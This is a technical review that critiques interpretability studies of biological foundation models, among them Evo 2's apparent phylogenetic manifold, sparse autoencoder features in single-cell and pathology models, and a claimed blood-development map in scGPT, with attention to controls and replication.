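Route lengths were roughly proportional to distances in the GTDB tree, except for the most distant pairs. Nearly all of those pairs included a member of Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with very small genomes and no cell walls. Goodfire suggests that the graph may not represent this order well, which fits the problem with isolated clusters.

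It is less clear that following the manifold improved the match. A later replication attempt lists Goodfire's correlation between route length and tree distance as 0.78. It gives 0.80 for the direct similarity of the embeddings, but that is a rank correlation, which only reflects how similarly the two measures order the pairs. A simple curve fitted to the direct angles might have straightened the relationship as well as the graph did. Computing the same type of correlation for both distances would settle whether the manifold helped.

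### A flat map in ten dimensions

Goodfire also looked for a flat version of the tree, a subspace in which direct similarity would match tree distance without measuring routes. It compares this to how a language model represents cities. One part of a city's embedding gives its latitude and longitude, while other directions hold facts about its language and culture.

To find the subspace, Goodfire trained a matrix W that reduces each species' embedding x from 4,096 numbers to ten. In outline, the loss is

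loss = distance error + α × ‖x − W⁺Wx‖²

The distance error measures how far the predicted distance between two species is from their distance in the tree. The prediction comes from the similarity of the ten-number versions of their embeddings, multiplied by a learned scale β. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts the ten numbers back into an embedding, so W⁺Wx is the part of x that lies in the subspace. The second term, weighted by α, therefore favours a subspace that captures much of the embedding. Goodfire included it mainly to measure how much of the variance the subspace explains.

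With ten dimensions, predicted and actual distances had a correlation of 0.98 on the training species, and the subspace explained about 70% of the variance between species averages. Averaging removes most of the variation within each genome, so the 70% doesn't measure how much of a single nucleotide's embedding concerns its species.

The correlation also needs caution, because W has 40,960 adjustable numbers and only about 2,400 species to fit. To test whether the result generalises, Goodfire removed about 20 whole branches of the tree, each with around 1% of the species, and trained W on the rest. The correlation for the removed branches was about 0.9. When Goodfire removed other species without removing whole branches, the subspace did as well as in training, presumably because most of those species still had close relatives in the training set. The 0.9 figure is therefore the better estimate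 for unfamiliar groups.

### A tree or a style of DNA?

Bacterial species differ in which codons they prefer for the same amino acid. Leucine, for example, has six. Their genomes also differ in their share of G and C and in how often each four-letter sequence appears. Related species tend to share these patterns, so a model that recorded only these patterns would also place related species near each other. Random sampling doesn't remove this signal, and averaging over 100,000 positions makes it clearer.

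Goodfire tested this explanation and found preliminary support for it. A standard machine-learning method predicted a species' position in the ten-dimensional subspace from the frequencies of all 340 combinations of one to four DNA letters in its genome. The predicted and actual positions had a correlation of about 0.9. The main axis of the subspace also varied with the frequencies of certain codons.

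A correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, so the subspace may contain something besides style. But the study lacks an obvious comparison, which is to train the same kind of matrix on the 340 frequencies, without Evo 2, and test it on the same removed branches. If that matrix also reached about 0.9, the study would give little reason to think that Evo 2 had learned more about phylogeny than counting letters would reveal.

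An untrained copy of Evo 2 would be another useful control. Lindsey and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings of 8,000-letter fragments to distinguish viral from bacterial DNA. The Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.974 with the trained model and 0.704 with random weights. Random networks evidently preserve a lot of information about their input DNA, and averaging the embeddings by species might bring out enough of it to reproduce part of the tree.

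Representing a genome's style can help Evo 2 predict the next letter. For example, every codon that starts with CT encodes leucine, but in a genome rich in G and C, the third letter is usually one of those two. Goodfire describes this as inferring the species from the DNA seen so far, much as a language model adapts to an author. The evidence fits equally well with a weaker description, in which Evo 2 infers the style without needing to represent ancestry.

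Species whose style has diverged from that of their relatives could show whether Evo 2 represents ancestry or style. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, is a fairly close relative of *E. coli*, but its genome has shrunk and has a very low share of G and C, like those of many Mycoplasmatales. *Buchnera* should lie near *E. coli* if Evo 2 represents ancestry, and closer to unrelated bacteria with similar letter frequencies if it represents style.

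### Comparing trees instead of distances

In an online discussion, critics of the study objected that letter frequencies and similar properties correlate with phylogeny but do not determine it. One critic proposed the stricter test of building a tree from the embeddings and comparing its branching order and branch lengths with those of the real tree. Biologists use phylogenies mainly for that information, which pairwise distances summarise poorly.

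In the four-species example, three sums of angles determine the branching order. A–B plus C–D is 28 degrees, A–C plus B–D is 54, and A–D plus B–C is 51. The smallest sum identifies the true pairs, A with B and C with D. The answer is clear here because the middle branch is long. If the distance were instead 0.60 within each pair and 0.62 across pairs, the sums would be 1.20, 1.24 and 1.24. Overestimating both within-pair distances by 0.03 would then raise the first sum to 1.26 and give the wrong tree. Across thousands of species with much larger distances, errors of this size would barely affect the overall correlation.

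The flat subspace has ten dimensions, so it can hold at most 11 points that are all equally far from one another. If more than 11 major groups of bacteria separated at about the same time, the subspace has to distort the distances between them. The correlation could still be 0.98 despite this distortion if most pairs of species are easier to place.

*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* runs a test close to the one the critic wanted on models that include Evo 2. It builds trees from the distances between embeddings of protein sequences and compares them with reference trees using the Robinson–Foulds measure. Each branch inside a tree divides the species into two sets, and the measure counts the divisions that appear in only one of the two trees. Applying this measure to Goodfire's species averages would test the bacterial tree directly.

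The critics also questioned whether Evo 2 uses the manifold. If similar genomes get similar embeddings, researchers can read distance on the evolutionary tree from the embeddings even if the model doesn't use that information. The researcher whose essay prompted the discussion replied that the important finding is that the manifold is compact and detectable. In the researcher's view, this compactness is some evidence that Evo 2 uses the manifold, and the geometry matters for interpretability methods whatever it represents.

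One critic replied that compactness adds little, because even a random projection to fewer dimensions roughly preserves distances. That argument is weaker for a space this small, because a random projection to ten dimensions typically changes each distance by about a fifth, which is too much for a correlation of 0.98. But Goodfire trained its projection to match the tree, so a good fit is still unsurprising, and the critic is right that a readable manifold is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

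### A partial replication

In October 2025, participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to reproduce the study in four and a half days with one graphics processor. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports the results for 2,458 species. They used the same layer, the same K and a ten-dimensional subspace, but their correlations with tree distance were far lower:

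| Measure | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Route through the graph | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Learned subspace | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The participants conclude that they reproduced the finding qualitatively. Some classes of bacteria formed distinct clusters in their subspace, and all the correlations were positive. But a correlation of 0.504 is poor for a matrix scored on the same species it was trained on. Goodfire's 0.98 is also a training figure, which makes the gap harder to explain. The participants mistakenly thought that Goodfire's figure came from removed branches and so wasn't comparable with their own.

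Their main suggestion is that their species, taken from three chunks of a public dataset, covered the tree unevenly. Uneven coverage may have contributed, but the gap is already large for direct similarity, which uses neither the graph nor the subspace, so the embeddings or the matching of genomes to the tree are more likely sources. The notes list both five samples per genome and 5% coverage. If only five stretches of 4,000 letters were used, they would cover 0.5% of a 4-million-letter genome, and the species averages would be much noisier than Goodfire's. Rerunning the analysis with Goodfire's species list and more stretches per genome would better test the original result.

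The dataset comes from a later stage of Evo 2's training, called midtraining. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* describes tags in the dataset's sequences, about one every 131,000 letters, that give each organism's classification from domain and phylum downwards, but not branch lengths. This matters for interpreting the original study because Evo 2 may not have had to discover the classification from DNA alone. Repeating the analysis on a copy of Evo 2 saved before midtraining would show how much of the tree depends on the tags.

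## What do sparse autoencoders find in models of single cells?

Researchers have trained SAEs on either pooled embeddings of whole cells or the vectors of individual genes, and the choice affects how they can label the features. Schuster used one vector per cell, as did Claye and colleagues, so they can compare their features with cell types, tissues and donors. Kendiukhov used one vector for every gene in every cell, so his features come with lists of genes.

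### Bone marrow cells in 20 dimensions

Most of Schuster's 2025 study concerns multiDGD, a model she helped to develop. multiDGD learns from each cell's RNA counts and from which stretches of its DNA are open enough for other molecules to reach. The main version she studied was trained on human bone marrow, where stem cells develop into red and white blood cells, and the full dataset has about 69,000 cells. multiDGD represents each cell with only 20 numbers. Of the SAE's 10,000 features, 5,318 stayed live.

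Schuster called a feature local if its activation was significantly higher in one cell type than in all the others, and global if it wasn't. Of the live features, 908 are local and 4,410 are global. This split was stable when she repeated the training. Most of the local features belong to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, or to cells that are developing into red blood cells. The number of cells of each type didn't explain why local features were concentrated in these types.

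Whether a feature counts as global or local depends on how finely the dataset labels its cells. This dataset divides B cells into several types, including transitional, naive and B1 cells, so a feature active in every B cell and nowhere else would count as global, but it would count as local if all B cells shared one label.

When Schuster ran the same cells through Geneformer, only 409 of 7,073 live features were local. She used one vector of 896 numbers per cell. Geneformer's users get this vector by averaging the vectors of the cell's genes, according to Kedzierska and colleagues. Schuster suggests that cell types may be harder to separate because Geneformer's vectors have more dimensions than multiDGD's. The training data probably matter too, because multiDGD was trained on these bone marrow cells, while Geneformer was trained on many tissues, and differences between marrow cells are only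 a small part of the variation across those tissues.

Schuster searched for a feature for red blood cell development and found 44 candidates. Each was more active in that lineage than elsewhere, and its average activation rose at every stage from stem cell to mature cell. So many features with the same profile are probably partly redundant, a drawback she had accepted in choosing a large dictionary. She picked feature 2306 after inspecting the candidates and testing which one moved stem cells furthest toward the mature stage. The genes associated with it were linked to gas transport and ion balance, as one would expect in cells full of haemoglobin.

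Feature 2306 was also moderately active in natural killer cells and some T cells, neither of which carries oxygen. Schuster interprets the feature as a general process that these cells share with red blood cells. Contamination is a simpler possibility, because red blood cells often burst during sample preparation and their haemoglobin RNA ends up in the droplets of other cells. Checking whether the feature's activity rises with haemoglobin counts across natural killer cells would help to distinguish the two explanations.

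She also examined one local feature for each of the three types of B cell. The feature for transitional B cells was associated with the response to interferon beta, a signalling protein that affects their early development. The feature for naive B cells was associated with a chemical change to histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, which she describes as a sign of ageing. Closed DNA is another sign, and the 35 naive B cells with the highest activations had about 24% less open DNA than the 3,483 with the lowest. This check is useful because it goes beyond gene lists, but it isn't independent, since multiDGD was trained on both measurements. A cell would also seem to have little open DNA if the laboratory recovered little DNA from it.

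### Labelling thousands of features automatically

Examining features by hand is too slow for thousands of them, so Schuster wrote a program called scFeatureLens. It takes about 30 seconds per feature and works in four steps:

1. Take the cells in the top 1% of activations, and up to 1,000 cells in which the feature is inactive.
2. Compare the two groups gene by gene, using the expression levels the model predicts for each cell.
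3. Keep the genes that differ at least twofold with a corrected p-value below 0.00001. If there are none, keep every gene with a corrected p-value below 0.05.
4. Test whether these genes overlap with Gene Ontology terms that contain 20 to 500 genes, and record every term with a p-value below 0.01.

scFeatureLens found at least one term for 82% of the live multiDGD features and 75% of the Geneformer ones. The average multiDGD feature had 95 terms and the average Geneformer feature 49.

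Some of these matches are probably due to chance. Across both models, 2,596 different terms appeared at least once. If the threshold of 0.01 applies to each term without further correction, as it seems to, a feature with no biological meaning could match up to 26 of them on average. Every term found for multiDGD also appeared for Geneformer, but this is weak evidence that the models agree. A term unrelated to anything in Geneformer could still match up to 71 of its 7,073 features by chance, so nearly complete overlap was likely anyway.

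A larger problem is the comparison group. If a feature is active in some monocytes, the top 1% will all be monocytes, while the inactive cells will be a mixture of T cells, B cells, developing red cells and others. The program will then find the genes that distinguish monocytes from the rest of the marrow, which will be nearly the same for every monocyte feature. This may be why some broad terms, mostly for immune responses and signalling, each appeared on more than 2,500 features. Schuster avoided the problem in her manual analysis of B cells by comparing cells of the same type, and Claye and colleagues avoid it by using counterfactual cells.

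Schuster also paired each multiDGD feature with a Geneformer feature so that the pairs shared as many terms as possible overall. The average similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two models' features group the same terms quite differently. She concludes that the models may share a broad structure while individual features serve different purposes. However, two SAEs trained on the same model might also score well below 1, and their score would be the natural baseline for the 0.16.

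### An atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

The largest study of this kind is a preprint by Kendiukhov from March 2026. For Geneformer, he trained SAEs with 4,608 features per layer on K562 leukaemia cells. For scGPT's 12 layers, he trained SAEs with 2,048 features per layer on 3,000 cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. He has put both sets of features online as searchable atlases, so other researchers can check individual features.

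About 52% of Geneformer's live features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one known gene set. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer is most active on CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, which are involved in cell division. Another is most active on genes that copy and repair DNA, such as MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51.

Other labels are less convincing. Kendiukhov's table of representative features includes one labelled "B cell activation", with ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1 among its top genes. But K562 cells come from a leukaemia of a different lineage, which produces red cells and some other white cells, and JAK1 carries signals in many kinds of cell. The genes may overlap with the B cell set, as the enrichment test found, but the set's name doesn't describe what Geneformer represents in these cells.

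The gap between 52% and 31% doesn't show that Geneformer has learned more biology. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's way of encoding expression spreads information more evenly across features. But the two SAEs also received different cells, and scGPT received at most 1,200 genes from each cell, while the K562 cells averaged 2,028. Both differences affect which genes can appear in a feature's top 20. Kendiukhov later trained Geneformer SAEs on a mixture that included the same immune, kidney and lung cells, and those SAEs' annotation rates would be a fairer comparison.

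Kendiukhov also compared features with 56 cell types. In layer 7 of scGPT, 99% of features were significantly associated with at least one. This is a weak test for features of individual genes. T cells express certain genes that other cells don't, so a feature active only on one of those genes will be associated with T cells even if it contains no information about the rest of the cell.

### How the labels change from layer to layer

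The share of labelled features in Geneformer is 59% in the first layer (layer 0), falls to 45% in layer 8, rises to 56% in layer 11 and is 47% in the last layer (layer 17). Kendiukhov divides the layers into four zones. In his account, the early layers represent molecular machinery, and the middle layers carry out more abstract computation that is harder to match to a gene set. He also says that layers 10 to 12 represent broader processes such as cell differentiation, and that the last layers specialise in the prediction.

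The drop of 13 percentage points is too large to be random variation among 4,608 features, but it might come from the labelling method. After one layer, a gene's vector probably depends mostly on the gene itself, so a list of 20 genes describes a typical feature well. Deeper layers probably have more features that represent the state of the cell, and the gene lists for these features can be almost arbitrary. This would explain the early decline without any "abstract computation", but not the recovery in layers 10 and 11.

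For scGPT, the share stays between 29% and 34% in every layer. With 2,048 features per layer, chance alone would produce differences of two or three points, so there is little sign of a pattern like Geneformer's. Kendiukhov describes scGPT's pattern as weaker but qualitatively similar, which seems to overstate the similarity.

He also followed the features of Geneformer's first layer through the model. Only 1.8% of them, or about 80, closely matched features in four to ten layers, and hardly any of these had a label. He concludes that each layer rebuilds the biological content. The persistent features could instead represent something gene sets don't describe, such as a gene's position in Geneformer's ranked list.

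### Modules of features

To see which features work together, Kendiukhov measured how often they are active on the same gene in the same cell. For features i and j, he calculated the pointwise mutual information

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))],

where P(i) is the share of positions at which feature i is active and P(i, j) is the share at which both are. In Geneformer, 32 of 4,608 features are active at each position, so an average feature is active at 0.7% of them. Two unrelated features of this kind would be active together at about 200 of the 4 million positions. If they are active together at 1,600, eight times as many, their PMI is log₂ 8, or 3.

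He connected pairs of features with a significantly high PMI and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide each layer's network into modules. The six modules in the first layer correspond to the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control, and the cell's skeleton and attachments. The eight in layer 11 include modules for cell differentiation, signalling within the cell, and the response to stress.

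The 141 modules in Geneformer are summed over 18 layers, each with 6 to 12 modules, so a module for mitochondria in one layer and another in the next count as two. Kendiukhov had set a target of at least 20 modules that match pathways, which two such modules per layer would exceed.

scGPT has five to seven modules per layer, and he takes the similar numbers as a sign that biology determines how many programs an SAE can find. But he ran the clustering algorithm at the same resolution on both models, and a higher resolution would have produced more modules. His pictures of the network can't settle whether the modules are well separated either, because they use only the connections within modules.

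He is more cautious about the modules when he discusses unlabelled features. Besides the small number of modules, he notes that he hasn't tested them by perturbing cells, and that features may be active together because they share statistical properties. One such property could be the genes they respond to. Two features that both respond to ribosomal genes will be active at the same positions in every cell, whether or not Geneformer uses them in the same computation.

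This also affects what Kendiukhov calls "information highways". More than 97% of the features in one layer had a PMI above 3 with at least one feature several layers later. Each feature has over 4,500 possible partners in the later layer, and features that respond to the same gene at different depths would easily exceed that threshold. One of the strongest connections runs from a feature for mTORC1, a protein complex that senses nutrients, to one for autophagy, the recycling process that mTORC1 controls. This may reflect the known pathway, or just an overlap between the two features' genes. Comparing their top genes would quickly show which.

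### Why the percentages are hard to compare

AIDO.Cell is another transformer trained on single cells. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* describes an SAE trained on the model's 12th layer with PBMC3K, a small public dataset of about 2,700 blood cells from one donor. About 64% of the features had a significant match in the Gene Ontology, compared with about 34% of the raw activations. Simon and Zou found a similar ratio between features and coordinates in ESM-2.

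The comparison within AIDO.Cell is more informative than comparing its 64% with figures from other models:

| Model | Cells used for the SAE | Features with a label |
|---|---|---|
| multiDGD | Bone marrow | 82% |
| Geneformer (one vector per cell) | Bone marrow | 75% |
| AIDO.Cell | Blood | 64% |
| Geneformer (one vector per gene) | Leukaemia line | 52% |
| scGPT (one vector per gene) | Immune, kidney and lung | 31% |

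The two figures for Geneformer, 75% and 52%, come from studies that used different model versions, cells, methods of choosing genes and thresholds. Any of these could account for the gap. Since Geneformer's own figures differ by 23 points between studies, we can infer very little about the models from the 12-point difference between AIDO.Cell and Geneformer.

AIDO.Cell's figures also come from a dataset with a single donor. A feature that reflects this donor's genes or the handling of the sample would be active in all the cells, or vary among them in ways that look biological. Finding out which features are general would require running the same SAE on cells from other donors. A separate question, for every row of the table, is whether an untrained copy of the model would give fewer labels.

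### Features examined by an immunologist

Claye and colleagues, whose preprint was under review in October 2025, studied embeddings from scGPT and from scVI, which isn't a transformer. The scGPT embedding is the 512-number vector of the model's special cell token, and the scVI embedding has 50 numbers. To compare SAE features with individual coordinates, they trained SAEs on about 592,000 immune cells from the Tabula Sapiens atlas, with 5,000 features for scGPT and 500 for scVI.

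In both models, many features were specific to one cell type, meaning that at least 70% of the cells that activated them were of that type. The blinded immunologist found features easier to interpret than coordinates, and the pathway test gave the same result. But nearly half of the features couldn't be interpreted by either method. Claye and colleagues think some of these may represent biology that nobody has described yet. They also point out that the immunologist had to consult resources that their viewing tool didn't include, such as an atlas of human proteins and published articles.

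Two of the features they give as successes are surprising in a dataset of immune cells. The immunologist labelled one scGPT feature "myocytes", which are muscle cells, and another as the final development of the flat, keratin-filled cells that line surfaces such as the skin. Both descriptions may fit the genes well, but the cells that activate these features are probably either wrongly labelled or carrying RNA from neighbouring tissue. If so, the features accurately describe flawed data, and a laboratory could use them to find contaminated samples.

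When Claye and colleagues matched features between their two collections of immune cells, the directions agreed more closely for scVI than for scGPT. The input may explain this difference more than the models do, because scGPT received 1,200 genes from each dataset and only 250 were the same. Some features still reappeared, including an scGPT feature for the interferon response that had genes such as IFIT2 and IFIT3 near the top in both datasets.

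Finally, Claye and colleagues tested whether the features keep the information in scGPT's embedding. Linear classifiers identified seven cell types with an accuracy of 0.86 from the features and 0.87 from the original coordinates. For the three phases of the cell cycle, the accuracies were only 0.49 and 0.48, respectively. They suggest that the embedding may not represent the cycle linearly.

Poor labels may explain this failure better than a closed curve alone, because a linear classifier can divide a circle into three arcs. Most immune cells aren't dividing at any given moment, but the software assigns every cell to a phase according to its marker genes, so for many cells the assigned phase could be little more than noise. The classifier's most heavily weighted features were at least plausible. The top one was active on known genes for cell division, while the most heavily weighted coordinates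 had no clear connection to cell division.

### One cell type, several features

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a 2025 bioRxiv preprint, studies the models scGPT and scFoundation. Its SAEs found features for both biological and technical signals, even in the pre-trained models, and the technical signals are a central finding. Many features carried information about cell types across several studies, but they often failed to combine it into a single general representation of the type.

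This matters because a main attraction of these models is the prospect of a common map of all cells. A laboratory that sequences a new tissue would like to identify its cells by their neighbours on the map. If T cells from one study activate one feature and T cells from another study activate a different one, there may be no reliable feature for T cells in a third study. Comparing patients from one study with healthy people from another also becomes risky, because a difference in their features could reflect either the disease or differences between the laboratories.

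The SAE may cause some of this fragmentation itself. Imagine that a model represents every T cell from study A as t + a, where t is a direction for T cells, a is a direction for the study, and the two are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE can describe the cell with two features at strength 1, for a total activation of 2, or with one feature along t + a, for an activation of √2, or about 1.4. Sparsity favours the single feature, "T cell in study A", even though the model has one direction for T cells in general. Ten cell types and five studies would require 50 combined features instead of 15 separate ones, but most dictionaries have room for thousands.

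A linear probe would help distinguish the two explanations. If a probe trained on T cells from several studies also identifies them in a study outside its training data, the embedding contains a general direction for T cells and the SAE has split it up. If the probe fails, the problem is more likely to be in the model. The result for scGPT and scFoundation is therefore a reason to doubt the common map but doesn't refute it.

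A 2026 version of the study, presented at an ICLR workshop, adds Geneformer and again reports both biological and technical features. The failure to unify cell types has been shown only for scGPT and scFoundation. Finding technical features can also be useful, since researchers can try to remove a feature they know represents a batch effect.

None of these groups studied UCE or TranscriptFormer, the two models with the strongest claims to a map of cells across species, and there is no well-known SAE study of either. Such a study would be especially useful for interpreting results like the closeness of sponge choanocytes to neurons in TranscriptFormer's embedding space. Biologists would have something to test if the two cell types share features for specific processes, such as releasing chemical signals, but the similarity would be much less interesting if they share only a few features for,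 say, small cells with little RNA.

### Features that a pathologist can see

One advantage of models of cell and tissue images over models of gene expression is that people can look at the input. PathAI, a company in Boston, trained a model called PLUTO on microscope images of tissue for diagnosing disease. In the preprint *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe PLUTO's embedding, which has 384 numbers per image. They first examined the individual coordinates and found that most mix several properties. Coordinate 27, for example, is higher for larger cells, for rounder cells and for a purple background.

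They then trained an SAE with eight times as many features on about 665,000 small images from breast, lung and prostate cancers. To interpret a feature, they looked at the images that activated it most. Some features responded to types of tissue or cell, such as red blood cells, mucus or dense groups of immune cells. Others responded to geometry, such as vertical fibres, and several responded to defects in the slide, including blur, surgical ink and damage from cutting the tissue.

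A pathologist can judge such a feature in seconds, without a database, because identifying red blood cells in an image is part of the job. A list of 20 genes is much harder to judge, even for an expert. Technical features such as ink on a slide are also easier to recognise than a batch effect in RNA counts, which may look like a list of ordinary genes.

Le and colleagues show four of the top 16 images for each of 12 chosen features, so a reader doesn't see typical features or typical activations. A feature whose strongest images all contain red blood cells might respond at moderate strength to anything red. Pathologists could guard against this by examining images from the whole range of activations without knowing how strongly each one activated the feature. Claye's immunologist similarly examined features and coordinates without knowing which were which.

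PathAI's later work uses cell counts, which do cover the whole range. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* reports that single features correlate strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in an image. Pathologists count these immune cells when they assess inflammation and some cancers. The representations seem to depend on training with pathology images, because the researchers didn't find them in another self-supervised model they used for comparison. A study with an almost identical abstract, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, was listed at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

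Plasma cells and other lymphocytes often gather in the same inflamed tissue, so a feature for general inflammation would correlate with the counts of both. Testing the plasma cell feature on images with many lymphocytes but no plasma cells would show whether it is specific to plasma cells. A pathologist can pick out suitable images.

Le and colleagues also tested whether PLUTO represents properties in the same way in different organs, a kind of test that the cell-type features of scGPT and scFoundation often failed. They trained a linear probe to predict the area of a cell's nucleus from images of breast cancer and applied it to images of prostate cancer. The correlation with the measured area was 0.62, about the same as the 0.59 for a probe trained on prostate images. For colour saturation, the correlation was 0.84 whether the probe was trained on breast or prostate images. This shows one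 way to test for a direction shared across organs, but not that PLUTO represents cells better than the other two models, because the area and colour of a nucleus are much simpler properties than a cell type.

The same preprint connects images with gene expression. Le and colleagues used tissue in which gene expression had been measured at each spot, and trained a probe on one breast cancer sample to predict the activity of COL1A2, a collagen gene. On an ovarian cancer sample, its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.83. The spots with high predictions showed long, thin cells on a pink background, as expected for the connective tissue that makes collagen. For WFDC2, a gene active in some tumours, the correlation between an ovarian and a uterine sample was lower, at 0.53. These figures are preliminary because they come from only three samples, but they suggest that image features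 could help explain gene features, and vice versa.

CytoSAE trains a sparse autoencoder using more than 40,000 images of single blood cells. Blood cells suit this method because haematologists already classify them by the shape of the nucleus and the granules around it. A feature that responds to a lobed nucleus therefore corresponds to something they are trained to notice.

In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on microscope images of cells, some with genetic changes. They combined a sparse dictionary algorithm with whitening, which rescales the embedding so that untreated control cells vary equally in every direction. Suppose control cells typically vary by 10 units in a direction related to size and by 0.1 in one related to texture. If a genetic change shifts both by 1 unit, whitening divides each shift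 by the normal variation, giving 0.1 for size and 10 for texture. The dictionary is then more likely to have a feature for the change in texture.

Researchers report that sparse autoencoders find features for cell types, genetic changes, and subtle changes in cell shape. An expert may not see these shape changes in a single image, but the researchers know which gene they altered in each cell. They can therefore test whether a feature distinguishes altered cells from controls without relying on visual inspection or a list of gene functions.

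## Does scGPT contain a map of blood-cell development?

Blood is a natural place to look for a manifold in a cell model because blood cells develop gradually along branching paths. Stem cells in the bone marrow give rise to progenitors, which can still become several kinds of cell. Some of their descendants become red blood cells (the erythroid branch), and others become granulocytes, monocytes, B cells or T cells. Monocytes can then turn into macrophages.

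Sequencing destroys a cell, so biologists can't measure the same cell twice to follow its development. Instead, they sequence many cells at different stages and infer an order from their gene expression. A cell's position in that order is its pseudotime. Typically, the user chooses a stem cell as the root, and the method links similar cells and measures how far each one lies from the root along the links. Diffusion pseudotime and Palantir, two established methods, measure this distance using random walks over the links. If the user chooses the wrong root, pseudotime can run backwards.

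The preprint *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that scGPT contains a compact map of blood-cell development. Kendiukhov also claims to have extracted the map as a small program that orders blood cells better than established methods.

### An automated search

Kendiukhov modelled the study on Goodfire's search for the bacterial tree in Evo 2. He first used two AI agents, one to run analyses and one to try to reject the results. They varied the biological target, the data taken from scGPT and the method of fitting a map. To pass, a candidate needed a p-value of at most 0.001 in a shuffling test and a correlation of at least 0.20 on each of three kinds of held-out data, among other requirements. Dozens of candidates failed before blood-cell development passed. Kendiukhov then continued the work by hand.

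The number of attempts is unlikely to explain the result. At least one of fifty meaningless candidates would reach a p-value this low only about 5% of the time, and the other requirements make a fluke even less likely. A paired candidate with a different biological target failed in the same pipeline, so the pipeline doesn't pass everything. But both candidates used scGPT, so comparing them can't show whether the signal came from scGPT or was already in the gene counts.

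The data came from the immune cells of the Tabula Sapiens atlas. Kendiukhov averaged all cells that shared a donor, a tissue and a cell type, which gave 298 groups from seven branches of blood development.

### What are the extracted matrices?

Each attention step in scGPT has eight parallel units called heads. Kendiukhov took a 1,200 × 1,200 matrix for each head and averaged these over the early, middle and late layers. If x lists a group's values for 1,200 genes, his method computes

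f(x) = [xA_early − xA_mid ; xA_mid − xA_late],

a list of 2,400 numbers. The differences are supposed to capture how scGPT's representation of a cell changes from layer to layer.

The matrices that Kendiukhov describes as value projections, the weights with which a head transforms each gene's embedding, are too large to be that. He states in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) that scGPT's embeddings have 512 numbers, so with eight heads each value projection should be 512 × 64. The larger size of 1,200 × 1,200 isn't a misprint, because a matrix of that size with four-byte numbers takes up 5.8 megabytes, and the version of his program with a single matrix takes up 5.9.

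The matrices are probably attention maps, which record how strongly each gene's vector draws on every other gene's. *Fine-tuning on Pre-trained Model with Batch Integration*, a tutorial from scGPT's developers, sets the input to 1,200 genes. According to the documentation of Helical, a software package that includes scGPT, attention maps have one row and one column per input position. This is an inference, because Kendiukhov doesn't explain how he computed the matrices. He could also have built gene-by-gene matrices by combining scGPT's weights with its gene embeddings.

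The distinction matters because attention maps depend on the cells that scGPT receives. If Kendiukhov used them, the method is not the "direct checkpoint export" he describes, and readers need to know which cells produced the maps. Using attention maps would also suggest a simpler account of what the matrices do. His *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) had found that scGPT's attention mostly reflects which genes are active together. Multiplying x by such a matrix replaces each gene's value with a weighted sum over related genes, which would help fill in RNA that the sequencing missed. A co-expression table computed from the raw counts might do this just as well.

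There is a similar problem with x. Kendiukhov describes the 298 groups as averages of scGPT embeddings, but those embeddings have 512 numbers each and can't be multiplied by a matrix with 1,200 rows. Almost certainly, x is gene expression, and the cells themselves never pass through scGPT when the program runs. This also explains why preparation took only about 100 seconds, compared with 5,164 seconds to compute scGPT embeddings for the same cells.

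### A map fitted to a known tree

The next step reduces the 2,400 numbers to ten with a learned matrix W. Writing f for f(x), and b for a learned offset,

z = W(f − b)

d̂ᵢⱼ = β × (angle between zᵢ and zⱼ)

loss = Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² + α‖W⁺z + b − f‖²

The loss has the same form as the one Goodfire used for its ten-dimensional version of the bacterial tree. The targets dᵢⱼ are developmental distances, such as the number of steps between two cell types in a hand-made ontology of blood-cell stages. If the ontology puts monocytes one step from macrophages and four steps from B cells, training pushes the angle between monocytes and B cells toward four times the angle between monocytes and macrophages.

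Kendiukhov therefore supplied the tree rather than finding it in scGPT. W has 24,000 adjustable numbers and there are only 298 groups, so a good fit to the training groups would mean very little. Here, "discovery" can only mean that the map also correctly places groups left out of training.

The strength of that result depends on which groups he held out. The target distance between two groups depends only on their cell types. If a held-out group contains monocytes and other monocytes remain in training, the map can get every distance right just by recognising monocytes. Holding out random groups or whole donors mostly tests this recognition. Holding out an entire branch is a better test, as with the bacterial tree.

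| Panel | Random groups held out | Donors held out | Branches held out | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 298 groups | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.382 | 0.979 |
| Large external, 616 groups | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.453 | 0.985 |
| Lung | 0.236 | 0.687 | 0.058 | 0.617 |

The middle three columns are rank correlations between predicted and target distances. The branch results are the most interesting, with moderate correlations of 0.382 and 0.453. Some correlation would be likely even without scGPT, because closely related blood cells express similar genes. Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours on the map were also neighbours in the original data, so it can be close to 1 even for a map with no biological meaning.

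The external rows of the table may describe maps that Kendiukhov refitted to each panel. He also ran a stricter test in which he trained the map on the internal groups, froze it and applied it to new data. The correlation was 0.607 on the large external panel and 0.500 on another panel of 165 groups from seven cohorts. So the map transfers to new cells, but it is less clear whether the large panel shows that it transfers to new people. That panel comes from the same atlas as the internal groups, and Kendiukhov excluded the cells he had already used but doesn't mention excluding their donors.

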